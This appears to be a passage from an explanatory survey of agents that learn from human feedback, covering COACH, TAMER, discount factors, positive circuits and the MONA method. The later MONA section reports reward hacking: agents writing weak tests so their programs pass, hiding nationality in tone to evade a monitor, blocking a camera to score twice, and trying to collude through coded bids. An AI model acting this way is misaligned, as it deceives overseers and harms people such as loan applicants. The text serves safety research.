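After feedback f, the preference for the action a that the agent took in state s changes by α × f × (1 − π(s, a)), where α is the step size and π(s, a) is the probability of taking a in s. The preference for every other action b in that state changes by −α × f × π(s, b). With three equally likely actions, α = 0.05 and f = 1, the preference for the praised action rises by 0.033 and the other two fall by 0.017 each. Praise always makes an action more likely, and the preferences stay the same when the trainer gives no feedback. The agent explores without a separate rule because every action keeps some probability.

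If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average, these updates follow the gradient of the agent's expected long-run reward and lead to a local optimum. She would need to know the agent's policy to give such feedback exactly, but in practice she estimates the policy from what she sees.

MacGlashan and colleagues link the advantage to three strategies that professional animal trainers use. The trainers reduce praise as the animal adopts a good action, give stronger feedback for bigger changes, and praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement but punish it later. The advantage follows all three patterns, as the step to the left in the table of readings shows.

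#### Three algorithms and three kinds of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues compared algorithms using a simulated trainer. The agent had to travel from one corner of an 8-by-5 grid to the next, along an edge lined with forbidden cells. "Task" feedback was 5 at the goal, −1 in a forbidden cell and 0 elsewhere. "Action" feedback was 5 at the goal, 1 for any other action that matched an optimal policy, −1 for a forbidden cell and 0 otherwise. "Improvement" feedback was the advantage over the agent's current policy. They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback type 99 times and stopped any episode that reached 1,000 steps.

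| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | learned well | could fail to learn | poor, but reasonable in a version that also credits earlier actions |
| Action | failed | best by a small margin | learned well |
| Improvement | struggled; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | very poor at first; 29% of runs never reached the goal in time | best |

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates long-run value, treats the trainer's numbers as rewards and adds them up. It failed under action feedback because it found positive circuits, loops that earned more approval than finishing. TAMER handled action feedback well because it doesn't add the numbers up. Under improvement feedback, TAMER's median run suddenly became comparable with COACH after about ten episodes, but the median doesn't reflect the 29 per cent of runs that timed out in all 100 episodes.

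The simulated TAMER differed slightly from the algorithm that Knox and Stone had tested with people. The update rule that MacGlashan and colleagues print adds a fifth of each feedback signal to the estimate without subtracting the prediction, so an action's score keeps growing as long as praise continues. The original rule might have produced a different failure rate. The simulated version also acted at random one time in five, so the failures happened despite frequent exploration.

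#### When the updates converge

The word "convergent" in COACH's name applies to advantage feedback. Shah and colleagues found that the original algorithm can settle on a poor policy under two other kinds of feedback. "Reward" feedback is the immediate reward of the task, and "policy" feedback is 1 if the action matches the trainer's target policy and 0 if it doesn't. The original algorithm has no discount factor, so it behaves as if γ were 1. In their example with 4 and 14 points, it always goes left, although going right is better when γ is below 0.6.

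A variant called E-COACH multiplies the update at step t of an episode by γ^t and lets each signal affect all the earlier actions of that episode. When the feedback is reward, each action's preference then receives credit for all the discounted reward that follows it, as in the textbook method REINFORCE. The same rule works when the feedback is advantage, because the advantages of a policy's own actions average zero from the next step on. Crediting an earlier action with later feedback therefore adds noise but no bias.

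For policy feedback, Shah and colleagues treat the trainer's ones and zeros as the rewards of a substitute task. If every optimal policy for the substitute task is also optimal for the real task, then a nearly optimal policy for the substitute is nearly optimal for the real task. Their proof assumes that E-COACH comes close to an optimal policy for the substitute task, but the result they use for this kind of algorithm guarantees only convergence to a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the policy is not at a maximum.

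They also ran E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning ten times each on a 10 by 10 grid. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback (reward, advantage and policy). TAMER learned a bad policy from reward feedback because it maximised immediate reward and ignored future reward. It also had difficulty with advantage feedback. They add that TAMER chooses correctly with policy feedback if it explores enough.

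Q-learning's success under policy feedback seems to contradict its failure in 2017. Shah and colleagues argue that an agent that always matches the target policy earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, and that a single mismatch removes a term from this sum. Because the sum is infinite, the argument doesn't cover tasks in which reaching the goal stops the approval. In the 2017 grid, reaching the goal did stop it, which is what made circling attractive.

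#### The robot

MacGlashan and colleagues also trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds. One of them acted as trainer, using a game controller to give signals of 1, 4 or −1. Credit for earlier actions faded by half in just under half a second for signals of 1 and −1, but in almost four minutes for a signal of 4, so one press could reinforce a whole sequence of actions.

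COACH learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each. Three were simple: following a ball, hiding from it, and approaching it when far away but backing off when near. To teach the robot to alternate between the ball and a cylinder, the trainer taught it to approach and turn away from each object separately. To teach it to go to the cylinder, the trainer first taught it to treat the ball as a lure, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave a signal of 4. TAMER learned only the three simple behaviours, and it tended to forget earlier behaviours as it learned new ones.

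MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced the forgetting in a small test. They used many rapid rewards to teach a robot running TAMER to stay still in front of the ball, and they taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The rapid rewards had added up to a large total, which the model learned to predict for staying. The single reward was smaller than predicted, so the update lowered the estimate for staying below the estimate for driving forward. TAMER ignores silence, so it can cope with a trainer who praises less often, but it has more difficulty with one who gives weaker praise.

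The test is convincing because the mechanism follows from TAMER's update rule. The rest of the comparison is less convincing because the only trainer had helped design COACH and used the strategies it was meant to exploit, and because the results are descriptions of behaviour without scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to deep networks and compares it with Deep TAMER in a 3D game.

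### Incentives, messages and silence

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) distinguish two purposes that feedback can serve. A teacher may give a dog a biscuit as an incentive to repeat an action, or to tell it that the action was correct. A dog that wants biscuits will often behave like one that wants to know what its teacher means. But if the teacher rewards every correct step along a path to a house, the dog that understands the message walks to the house, while the one that wants biscuits walks back and forth on the path indefinitely to collect more.

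If someone's feedback would give a learner a net reward for going in a circle, that is therefore evidence that she meant it as a message. Ho and colleagues had people teach virtual dogs to walk along the edge of a 3 by 3 grid to a house, avoiding a garden of four tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people rated 24 isolated steps, each by a different dog, on a scale from a shock to a few treats, and answered questions about which sequences of rewards and punishments a dog would find worthwhile. Judged by their own answers, 36 of the 39 had given feedback that would make it worthwhile for a reward-seeking dog to go round in circles. On average, a dog that walked up the path and returned to the start through the garden would have earned a net 1.20, on a scale where a shock is −1 and a few treats are 1.

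People who rate isolated steps by different dogs never see a learner exploit their feedback, so Ho and colleagues ran two further sets of experiments. In the first, people taught a single dog that improved over time. In the second, they taught learning programs that treated the feedback either as reward or as a message. People still showed a strong bias towards using feedback to communicate. Changing the labels on the scale also made little difference. With purely physical rewards and punishments, 36 of 40 people produced circuits, and with purely verbal ones, 35 of 40 did.

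This favours the myopic agent over one that adds up approval over time. Ho and colleagues describe a learner that treats feedback as a message. It starts with a set of possible target policies, uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of those that fit the feedback, and takes the action most likely to be correct. It has no reason to look ahead to future approval.

But trainers don't always use feedback to show which action is best. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 participants by their patterns of feedback, only 15 were in the group that rewarded correct actions and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 mostly judged whether the tile was permitted, so they rewarded a dog for walking along the path in the wrong direction. If such a trainer rates both directions alike, a greedy agent has no basis for choosing between them. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have wanted to teach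 "stay on the path" before teaching the rest.

People also seem to expect others to look for a message in punishment. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one.

A trainer's silence can also be evidence about whether an action was right. As MacGlashan and colleagues describe it, SABL, a method that Loftin and colleagues published in 2015, treats each signal as evidence about the trainer's target policy and learns how often she gives explicit praise and punishment. Suppose she praises 80% of correct actions, punishes 20% of wrong ones and otherwise does nothing. She is then silent after 20% of correct actions and 80% of wrong ones. If an action was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, silence raises the probability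 that it was wrong to 0.8. With a trainer who punishes readily and seldom praises, silence would suggest that the action was right.

TAMER ignores the information in a trainer's silence. SABL uses it, but assumes that feedback doesn't depend on the agent's current policy, so it could misinterpret the silence of a trainer who stops praising an action because the agent has mastered it. In COACH, silence leaves the policy unchanged, which is appropriate when the trainer is satisfied with it.

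A trainer's feedback may also refer to something the agent hasn't done yet. Thomaz and Breazeal let people train an agent in a virtual kitchen and reward it for particular objects by clicking on them. Knox and colleagues recount that 15 of the 18 trainers gave positive feedback on an empty bowl or tray when the agent faced it, although the agent had never touched those objects. Thomaz and Breazeal concluded from this and from interviews that many people reward what the agent is about to do as well as what it has just done. TAMER's delay model can only assign credit to past actions. If a trainer shouts at a robot that is rolling towards a stairwell, the model assigns the blame to the last few movements, which may be accurate enough. If she praises an agent for turning towards the right object, it may learn only to turn and look. Knox and colleagues knew of no obvious rule for dividing credit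 between past and intended actions, and suggested that cues from the trainer might show how to divide it.

### An advantage mistaken for a reward

The meaning of feedback also decides what an agent should do with the function it has learned. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, studied this for a different kind of feedback, in which a person compares two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The usual way to learn from such choices is to find a function g that makes them likely under

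P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the sums of g over the steps of each clip. Most researchers assume that people compare the rewards within the clips, and so call g a reward function. Knox and colleagues argue that people are more likely to compare how far each clip departs from the best possible behaviour. The function g is then the optimal advantage,

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

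which measures an action against the best policy instead of the agent's current one. It is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for all others.

In the flowerbed example, suppose one clip shows the dog going left from the start and coming back, and another shows it going up and then right. Both lose 2 points, so a person who compared rewards would have no preference. The first clip scores −2 under A* and the second scores 0, and most people would surely prefer the second.

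If the agent has learned A*, choosing greedily is correct, because the action with the highest value in each state is a best action. An agent that mistook A* for a reward function and maximised its sum over time would, in principle, also behave well, because the highest possible total is 0 and the agent can reach it only by taking a best action every time. Its planning would be unnecessary, though, since the values in the current state already identify a best action.

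The learned version of A* can differ from the true A* by a constant. If both clips have the same length, adding a constant to g at every step changes both sums equally and leaves the preferences as they were, so the data don't determine the constant. This doesn't affect a greedy agent, since the order of the actions stays the same, but it can affect an agent that adds the values up.

Suppose the learned function is A* − 3 at every step of the flowerbed task. The four correct steps to the house total −12. Going right scores −4 − 3 = −7 and the step from the flowers to the house scores −3, for a total of −10. An agent that maximizes its total score therefore tramples the flowers. If the function is A* + 1.5 instead, stepping up from the start scores 1.5 and stepping back down scores −0.5, so this agent gains 1 point per round trip and never goes to the house. With either function, a greedy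 agent goes up and then straight to the house.

Knox and colleagues tested what happens when an agent treats a learned advantage function as reward instead of acting greedily on it. They ran 1,080 tests in 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences, varying the number of preferences, the length of the clips and the amount of noise. They predicted that an agent treating the function as reward would avoid ending the task if some loop had a positive total, and would try to end it if every loop had a negative total. The two uses of the function led to different performance in only 75 runs, and 73 of those matched the prediction. The other two were near-ties between almost optimal policies. Mistaking the function for reward is therefore often harmless, and it can even speed up learning, since Q-learning needed less experience with the learned advantage as its reward than with the true reward.

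Knox and colleagues also found a partial fix, which is to let clips continue past the end of the task with steps where nothing happens and the reward is 0. This moved the highest learned value in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. Subtracting that highest value in every state removed the difference in behaviour, but they advise against this in practice because it could change which policy is best if people had in fact been comparing rewards. They apply the same analysis to the reward models that companies use to train language models.

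A program generated the preferences in these experiments by using A* to judge clips, so the experiments show what follows if people judge that way. Knox and colleagues cite their own earlier work as evidence that this model fits human choices better than the sum of rewards does. But A* is negative for a detour whatever the dog did before, so the people who praised a formerly bad dog for a detour were not judging by A*. They were giving live ratings of an animal they thought was learning, whereas people who compare two clips may have no earlier behaviour to compare them with.

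## Immediate approval or approval over time

In the flowerbed task, an upward shift in the learned values was enough to keep a far-sighted agent from ever reaching the house. Trainers who give live feedback tend to cause a similar shift, because most of them praise more than they punish. An agent that adds up their approval may therefore gain more by continuing to collect it than by finishing the task.

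### Positive circuits

Suppose a trainer is teaching a robot to reach a goal 19 steps away, and gives an approval signal of 1 for each step along the path. Near the start, the robot can also step back and forth between two cells. The trainer gives a signal of 1 for the step out and 0 for the step back, so this loop earns an average of 0.5 per step. Such a loop is called a positive circuit because it earns net approval each time round. The episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, so it can earn nothing more.

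For a robot with discount factor γ, the two options are worth

loop: 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

path: 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁸ = (1 − γ¹⁹) / (1 − γ).

| γ | Value of the loop | Value of the path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 8.6 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 17.4 |
| 1 | infinite | 19 |

The path has the higher return when γ¹⁹ is below 0.5, or γ is below about 0.96. Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) connected this known reinforcement learning problem to human feedback, using the example of a loop that earns 0.5 per step. It misprints the loop's value at γ = 0.99 as 100, and their 2014 paper gives the correct figure of 50. At γ = 1, the usual setting for tasks that end at a goal, a loop with positive total reward is worth more than any finite reward for reaching the goal.

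Lowering γ a little may not be enough. Suppose the trainer gives 1 point for every step forward and 0 for every step back. One step from the goal, the robot can finish for 1 more point or step back and forward indefinitely, which is worth γ/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.9 that is about 4.7 points, so the robot walks 18 steps towards the goal and then turns round. To make it finish, the trainer would have to give it 5 points for reaching the goal if γ = 0.9, and 50 if γ = 0.99. A myopic robot needs no bonus, because it only compares the 1 point for a step forward with the 0 for a step back.

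The trainer could also prevent loops that earn net positive reward by punishing each step back as strongly as she praises a step forward. Knox and Stone suspected that people would find it very unnatural to leave no such loops anywhere. They added up the positive and negative signals given by each of 27 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris and 19 who had done so in Mountain Car. The positive total was larger for 45 of the 46 people, and the two totals were equal for the other. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents cleared fewer than ten rows a game gave more praise than punishment.

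In Thomaz and Breazeal's virtual kitchen, 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive than negative signals in the first quarter of the session, when the agent was usually at its worst. Trainers therefore seem to give praise for more than good behaviour, and they seem to do so even when the agent isn't myopic, since this one had a discount factor γ of 0.75.

Earlier researchers had used low discount factors without remarking on it. Programmers who write a reward function by hand rarely set γ below 0.9, but Knox and Stone found that most earlier systems that learned from human signals used values of 0.7 to 0.9. They obtained some of these values by writing to the researchers. The apparent exception used γ = 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so approval one second ahead received only about 13% of its full weight (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

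### Changing only the discount factor

To test the argument, Knox and Stone first reused the feedback of the 19 Mountain Car trainers. They fitted an approval model to each trainer's record and kept it fixed. They then trained agents to drive the car using a version of Sarsa(λ) that searched up to three steps ahead, with the model's predictions as the reward and discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent ran for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps, and Knox and Stone measured its performance over the last 500 episodes.

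At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, a car that never reached the hilltop within the limit, and 18 of them led to the same result at γ = 0.99. The learning algorithm was working as intended, since with every model the agent collected more predicted approval per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Many of the agents drove well at first and got worse as they learned. All five agents that Knox and Stone watched at γ = 1 were going round in a circuit.

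The models were fixed, so differences in the trainers' feedback cannot explain this result. But the trainers had given that feedback to myopic agents. A trainer who sees her agent running in circles might change how she trains it, and recorded feedback can't show that change.

In the next experiment, people could react to what the robot did. Knox and Stone recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to teach a simulated robot to find water as fast as possible in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Each trainer's robot used one of five discount factors. A session ended when the robot had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. Knox and Stone kept 42 trainers after excluding some people, such as those who gave hardly any feedback.

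The agent was the one that Knox and Stone later named VI-TAMER. It learns the approval model Ĥ in the usual way, but it also knows the map of the maze, and it uses both to compute how much approval it can expect from each cell. This computation, called value iteration, repeats the update

V(s) ← maxₐ [Ĥ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′)V(s′)],

where the sum runs over the cells s′ that the robot could reach next and T is the probability of getting there. One sweep updates all 30 cells, and the agent makes about 40 sweeps during each step of 0.8 seconds. It then takes the action with the highest value of the expression in brackets. At γ = 0 the sum drops out and the agent behaves like TAMER. At other values it responds to a change in Ĥ within a few steps, so if it behaves badly, the likely cause is what it maximises and not a failure to maximise it.

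Knox and Stone show the success rates in a chart and print only the results of Fisher's exact tests, which give the probability of a difference at least this large if the discount factor had no effect. The counts below for γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 reproduce these probabilities. The range for γ = 0.99 follows from their statement that performance fell consistently as γ rose.

| γ | Trainers | Agents that reached the goal five times | Test against γ = 0 |
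|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 | p = 0.4444 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | p = 0.0325 |
| 0.99 | 7 | 1 to 3 | not reported |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | p = 0.0006 |

The groups are small, but the difference between the two ends of the table is too large to attribute to chance. The experiment also avoids the problem with comparing GUIDE to c-Deep TAMER, where the two methods differed in much more than their discount factors.

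The balance of praise and punishment fits the explanation. Knox and Stone found that, in each group, the trainers whose agents never reached the goal had higher ratios of praise to punishment than all the others. The ratio separating the two sets of trainers fell as γ rose, so more far-sighted agents failed at lower ratios. Everyone who trained a myopic agent gave more praise than punishment, while most of those with γ at 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment. People did adapt to a higher γ, but often not enough for the agent to reach the goal. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

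Since the maze has a finite number of cells, Knox and Stone could search each trainer's learned model for positive circuits. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models (83.3%). Their later papers give this result as 66.7% and 86.6%, neither of which matches the count. Half of the trainers who punished more than they praised still had models with a positive circuit. The seven trainers whose models had none all gave less than 0.63 points of praise for every point of punishment.

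### Removing the end of the task

A far-sighted agent avoids the goal because the approval stops there. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone tried making the task continuing instead of episodic. Whenever the robot moved into the goal cell, it was returned to the start, and its value calculation included the approval it expected after the restart. The trainer still saw a series of separate attempts.

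In the example with the 19-step path, the robot can now repeat the path forever and earn 1 a step. This is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, while the loop is worth 50. The path is worth twice as much as the loop at every γ below 1. More generally, if a trainer raises all her signals by a constant c, she adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy in a continuing task, so the best policy stays the best. In an episodic task, the same increase favours policies that take longer to finish.

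Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 trainers. The agents reached the goal five times with 14 of 20 trainers at γ = 0.9, 19 of 23 at γ = 0.99 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. The myopic agents did about as well as those at 0.99. No two groups differed significantly, though the difference between 0.99 and 1 came close (p = 0.0574). A poor result at γ = 1 is unsurprising because, in a task without an end, every policy that keeps earning approval has an infinite total, so the agent has no proper basis for choosing between them. Knox and Stone describe the result at 0.99 as the first known case of an agent learning successfully from human signals while looking far ahead.

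Continuing tasks thus make foresight possible, but that doesn't mean foresight helps. To test whether it does, Knox and Stone took the trained agents that had reached the goal five times and started each one from ten different cells that were not on the best route, some of which it might never have visited. Of the 19 such agents with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten cells within 100 steps, and success was generally more common at higher discount factors. However, agents with different discount factors may have explored different parts of the maze during training, which could account for some of the difference.

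They also blocked the best route two cells below the goal, so the agent had to find another. With γ = 0.99, 9 of the 19 agents found one, as did one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and one of 12 at γ = 1. No agent with γ below 0.9 did. A myopic agent had learned which way to turn in each cell, which no longer helped. At 0.99, some agents had learned enough about where they would get approval to work out a new route from the map. The other ten had not, so a high discount factor makes it possible to learn the goal but doesn't ensure it. If a trainer approves only of steps along her favourite route, the agent can't learn from her approval how to value another one.

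### When the agent can't plan everywhere

VI-TAMER can update every cell 40 times per step because there are only 30 cells. In a larger task, an agent has to concentrate on the states it can reach soon. Knox and Stone built a second planner, aVI-TAMER, which simulates sequences of 40 steps from the robot's present position and updates only the values of the states in those sequences. Many standard algorithms, including Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), share this bias toward nearby states.

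With γ = 0.99 and the continuing maze, switching to the local planner undid much of the gain. The median agent took 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. The local planner made fewer updates, a median of 589 per step compared with 4,800. Knox and Stone doubt that this mattered much, since four times as many updates would have added less than one step to the depth the planner could search exhaustively.

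Their explanation is again that people give too much praise. All values start at zero. When the trainer praises the robot near the start, the cells there gain value while unvisited cells stay at zero, so the robot tends to stay in the part of the maze it has already visited. It then never gets the feedback near the goal that would lead it there. Maps of the learned values support this account, showing that many distant cells were never updated.

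With the local planner, making the task continuing brought no clear overall improvement. Among agents that completed an early episode by the shortest route, about 37% later fell back into worse behaviour in the continuing version, compared with 78% in the episodic version. However, these groups had only 11 and 9 agents respectively (p = 0.0923).

Knox and Stone found a similar pattern in 2014 when they reran the 19 fixed Mountain Car models in a continuing version of the task, where reaching the hilltop returned the car to the start. The car did better in this version at every γ from 0.3 upwards, and at γ = 0.99 it took an average of 153 fewer steps per episode. It did best on average at γ = 0.7, where it was 8.4 steps faster than the myopic car, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.246). It still drove badly above γ = 0.9. This suggests that modest foresight does little harm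 when planning is imperfect, though the trainers had trained myopic agents, which may favour low values of γ.

The maze experiments had another weakness. If reaching the goal is the only way to end an episode, a trainer can succeed by punishing everything, because a far-sighted agent then ends the episode as quickly as it can. Knox and Stone therefore added a pit that also ended the episode and was closer to the start than the goal was, so that punishing everything sends the agent into the pit.

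All the agents in this experiment had γ = 0.99. VI-TAMER did much better in the continuing version than in the episodic one on all three measures: whether it reached the goal ten times (p < 0.0001), how many episodes it finished (p = 0.0022) and how soon it first reached the goal (p = 0.0128). In the episodic version, the local planner was more likely than VI-TAMER to reach the goal ten times (p = 0.0365). An agent with the wrong objective can therefore do worse at the task when it plans better. Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was worse at finding positive circuits and so was less often trapped in them.

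They advise using a myopic agent for present applications and studying far-sighted agents in continuing tasks. The evidence supports this advice for tasks like these, where the agent has a goal to reach and a trainer presses keys for 1 and −1. They warn that other keys, values or instructions might change the results.

### What myopia gives up

A myopic agent needs approval for each action it is to take, as in the flowerbed task, so the trainer has to micromanage it. A far-sighted agent could in principle need much less guidance. If the trainer gave −1 for every step and 0 for reaching the goal, these two numbers would define the task of getting there quickly. The agent could then work out the route, find a new one when something blocked it, and perhaps discover one that the trainer did not know.

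In exchange, the myopic agent only has to solve a supervised learning problem, for which there are well-developed tools. An agent that learns long-run values must estimate quantities that depend on its own future behaviour and on an approval model that keeps changing.

Myopia also limits an agent to what its trainer can judge to be good, though the agent can still play better than she does. Most of the Deep TAMER agents, for instance, beat their trainers at Bowling. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove a result in *MONA* that helps explain this. Suppose the trainer has her own policy π, and rates each action by the expected total reward if the agent takes it and she follows π from then on. Her rating is Q^π(s, a). An agent that always takes the highest-rated action does at least as well as π in every state, for the same reason that switching to the highest-advantage action is an improvement.

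Suppose a chess player often blunders because she considers only one or two moves. If she can judge fairly well how she would do after any move someone shows her, an agent that plays the move she rates highest will avoid many of her blunders. If she could rate each move by the result of perfect play afterwards, the agent would play perfectly. With her actual ratings, though, it will never play a brilliant move that looks like a mistake to her. A far-sighted agent with a correct reward for winning could learn to play such a move by finding that it leads to wins.

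### Using the limit as a safeguard

An action that the trainer would not understand may be brilliant, or it may obtain reward in a way she would not want. The second possibility is another reason to keep an agent myopic. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for myopia on these grounds in 2014, when he proposed what he called approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each action if she considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. An overseer is a trainer in a wider sense, someone whose judgement the agent tries to predict even when she is not watching.

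Christiano contrasted an approval-directed agent with one that pursues a goal. If designers state the goal slightly wrongly, a capable goal-directed agent may work against them, and it has a reason to hide that it is doing so. An approval-directed agent has no separate goal to protect. If its overseer is tired and rates actions carelessly, the agent should behave carelessly too, and she will probably notice. The drawback is that the agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer.

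His proposal also shows that when a greedy agent is unsure about something its overseer knows, the overseer's ratings need to reflect how much is at stake as well as rank the actions correctly. Suppose the agent believes there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and the overseer knows whether it will. If she always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back 0.01, so the agent drives. If she instead rated a fatal crossing −1,000, driving would have an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01, and the agent would turn back.

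An agent that searches widely for the highest-rated action may find one that the overseer rates highly by mistake, or one whose description misleads her. Ignoring later approval doesn't solve this problem, because the mistake is in the rating of a single action. Christiano hoped to deal with it by strengthening the overseer as the agent improved.

### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, turned a similar idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). They are concerned with reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through behaviour its designers would not want. They distinguish hacks that need only one step from multi-step hacks, which need at least two. For example, an agent might prepare a trick in one step and use it to gain reward in a later one.

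Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because the later profit counts towards the value of the preparation. MONA trains each action only on

r(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, her estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent has γ = 0, so all its foresight comes from her. It may know that an odd-looking preparation would pay off later, but training does not reinforce the preparation unless she approves of it at the time.

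MONA agents are myopic, like TAMER agents, but for a different reason. Knox and Stone ignored later approval because trainers already think ahead and praise too much, whereas Farquhar and colleagues ignore later reward so that the agent does not learn plans nobody has understood. Their condition on approval is also stricter, because a Tetris trainer reacts after she has seen the piece land, but an overseer under MONA must judge an action by what she expects it to lead to, without seeing the result.

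#### Three tests

The comparisons between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards and changed only whether rewards from later steps affected the training of earlier ones. They therefore resemble the maze experiments with different discount factors, except that all the feedback came from programs and language models instead of people.

In the programming test, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) read a problem description and wrote ten tests for a solution. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how fully they covered the problem. The agent then wrote a program and earned reward according to how many of its own tests the program passed. Over ten training runs, agents trained in the ordinary way learned to write correct but very simple tests, which a bad program could pass. They earned high reward, but their programs did poorly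 on better tests that the researchers had held back. MONA agents earned less reward but wrote better programs. The starting point was artificial, because the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, to leave room for improvement.

In the loan test, the agent rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. The ordinary agents learned to convey nationality through tone. One described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and an otherwise identical English applicant's finances with concern, and the monitor did not detect this.

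When the researchers swapped only the nationalities in the applications, the ordinary agents' performance collapsed. The MONA agents' performance hardly changed, and they scored about as high as possible without using nationality. The monitor seems to have done little to make the ordinary agent hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still didn't mention it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

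The third test, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The episode should end after one box, but it ends only if the camera detects the box going in. An agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole, which increases its total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this. The MONA agent, whose approval came from the value function of a well-behaved policy, put one box in the hole and stopped.

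Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to that approval. When the errors were large, the fully myopic agent often failed to complete the task, and an agent that looked a few steps ahead did better. Even then, agents within a range of horizons completed the task without blocking the camera. Full myopia may therefore not be the best setting when the overseer is poor.

#### Approval that depends on results

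An overseer could make her ratings more accurate by trying out an action and seeing what happens. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. They passed each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and used the result of the copy's decision as approval for the rewriting. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, and the fixed copy responded to it. The agent was still myopic, but the approval it maximised now included the profit from the trick.

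The overseer can base her approval on anything from her immediate judgement of an action to its final outcome. The safest option is to ask whether the action would help her if she had to finish the task herself. It is usually more practical to judge how useful the action would be if the agent continued, without watching it continue. She could also consult better predictors, such as a prediction market, but these might predict a high reward without revealing that it came from a trick. At the far end, she waits for the final outcome and assigns credit to the earlier actions, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

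This creates a difficulty for human trainers that did not arise in the earlier experiments. People give better feedback when they can see consequences, so it is natural to let them. This is harmless in Tetris or a maze, where consequences are easy to judge, but risky when an agent can arrange consequences that look good but are not.

#### Costs and criticism

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming test, the agent could still write a program that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers. It could also persuade an overseer that an action is better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, but nobody knows how small that is for a very capable agent. The effect of exploiting an approval model's errors within a single answer is a question for language-model training.

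Farquhar and colleagues also give an example in which a longer horizon doesn't bring more reward. In a three-step decision problem, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the start that looks better over two steps leads to a trap. A shorter horizon doesn't guarantee safety either. An agent might prepare for a hack without planning to, because the preparation is rewarding in itself, and then carry out the hack. They think this is much less likely than finding the hack by planning.

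A more basic objection is that a model trained on immediate reward might still learn to plan towards ends of its own. Richard Ngo questioned the value of myopic training for this reason in 2020, and Farquhar and colleagues cite him. MONA removes a reason for the agent to learn multi-step hacks, but a language model may already have aims or habits from earlier training. The MONA experiments don't settle this, since they used small tasks and a model with no known tendency to plan towards its own ends.

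The loss in performance is harder to measure, because in all three tests the extra reward from looking ahead came from cheating. A fairer test would include long-range plans that are good but hard to understand. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to find a move like move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. For the systems of early 2025, they advised developers to rely on monitoring and correct reward hacking when they noticed it, and to keep MONA mainly for later systems whose hacks people could not detect.

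They also report a fourth test that did not work. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried to collude, including through hints in their messages and codes in their bids, but went back to honest bidding. MONA agents also bid honestly, so the test showed no difference between the two kinds of training.

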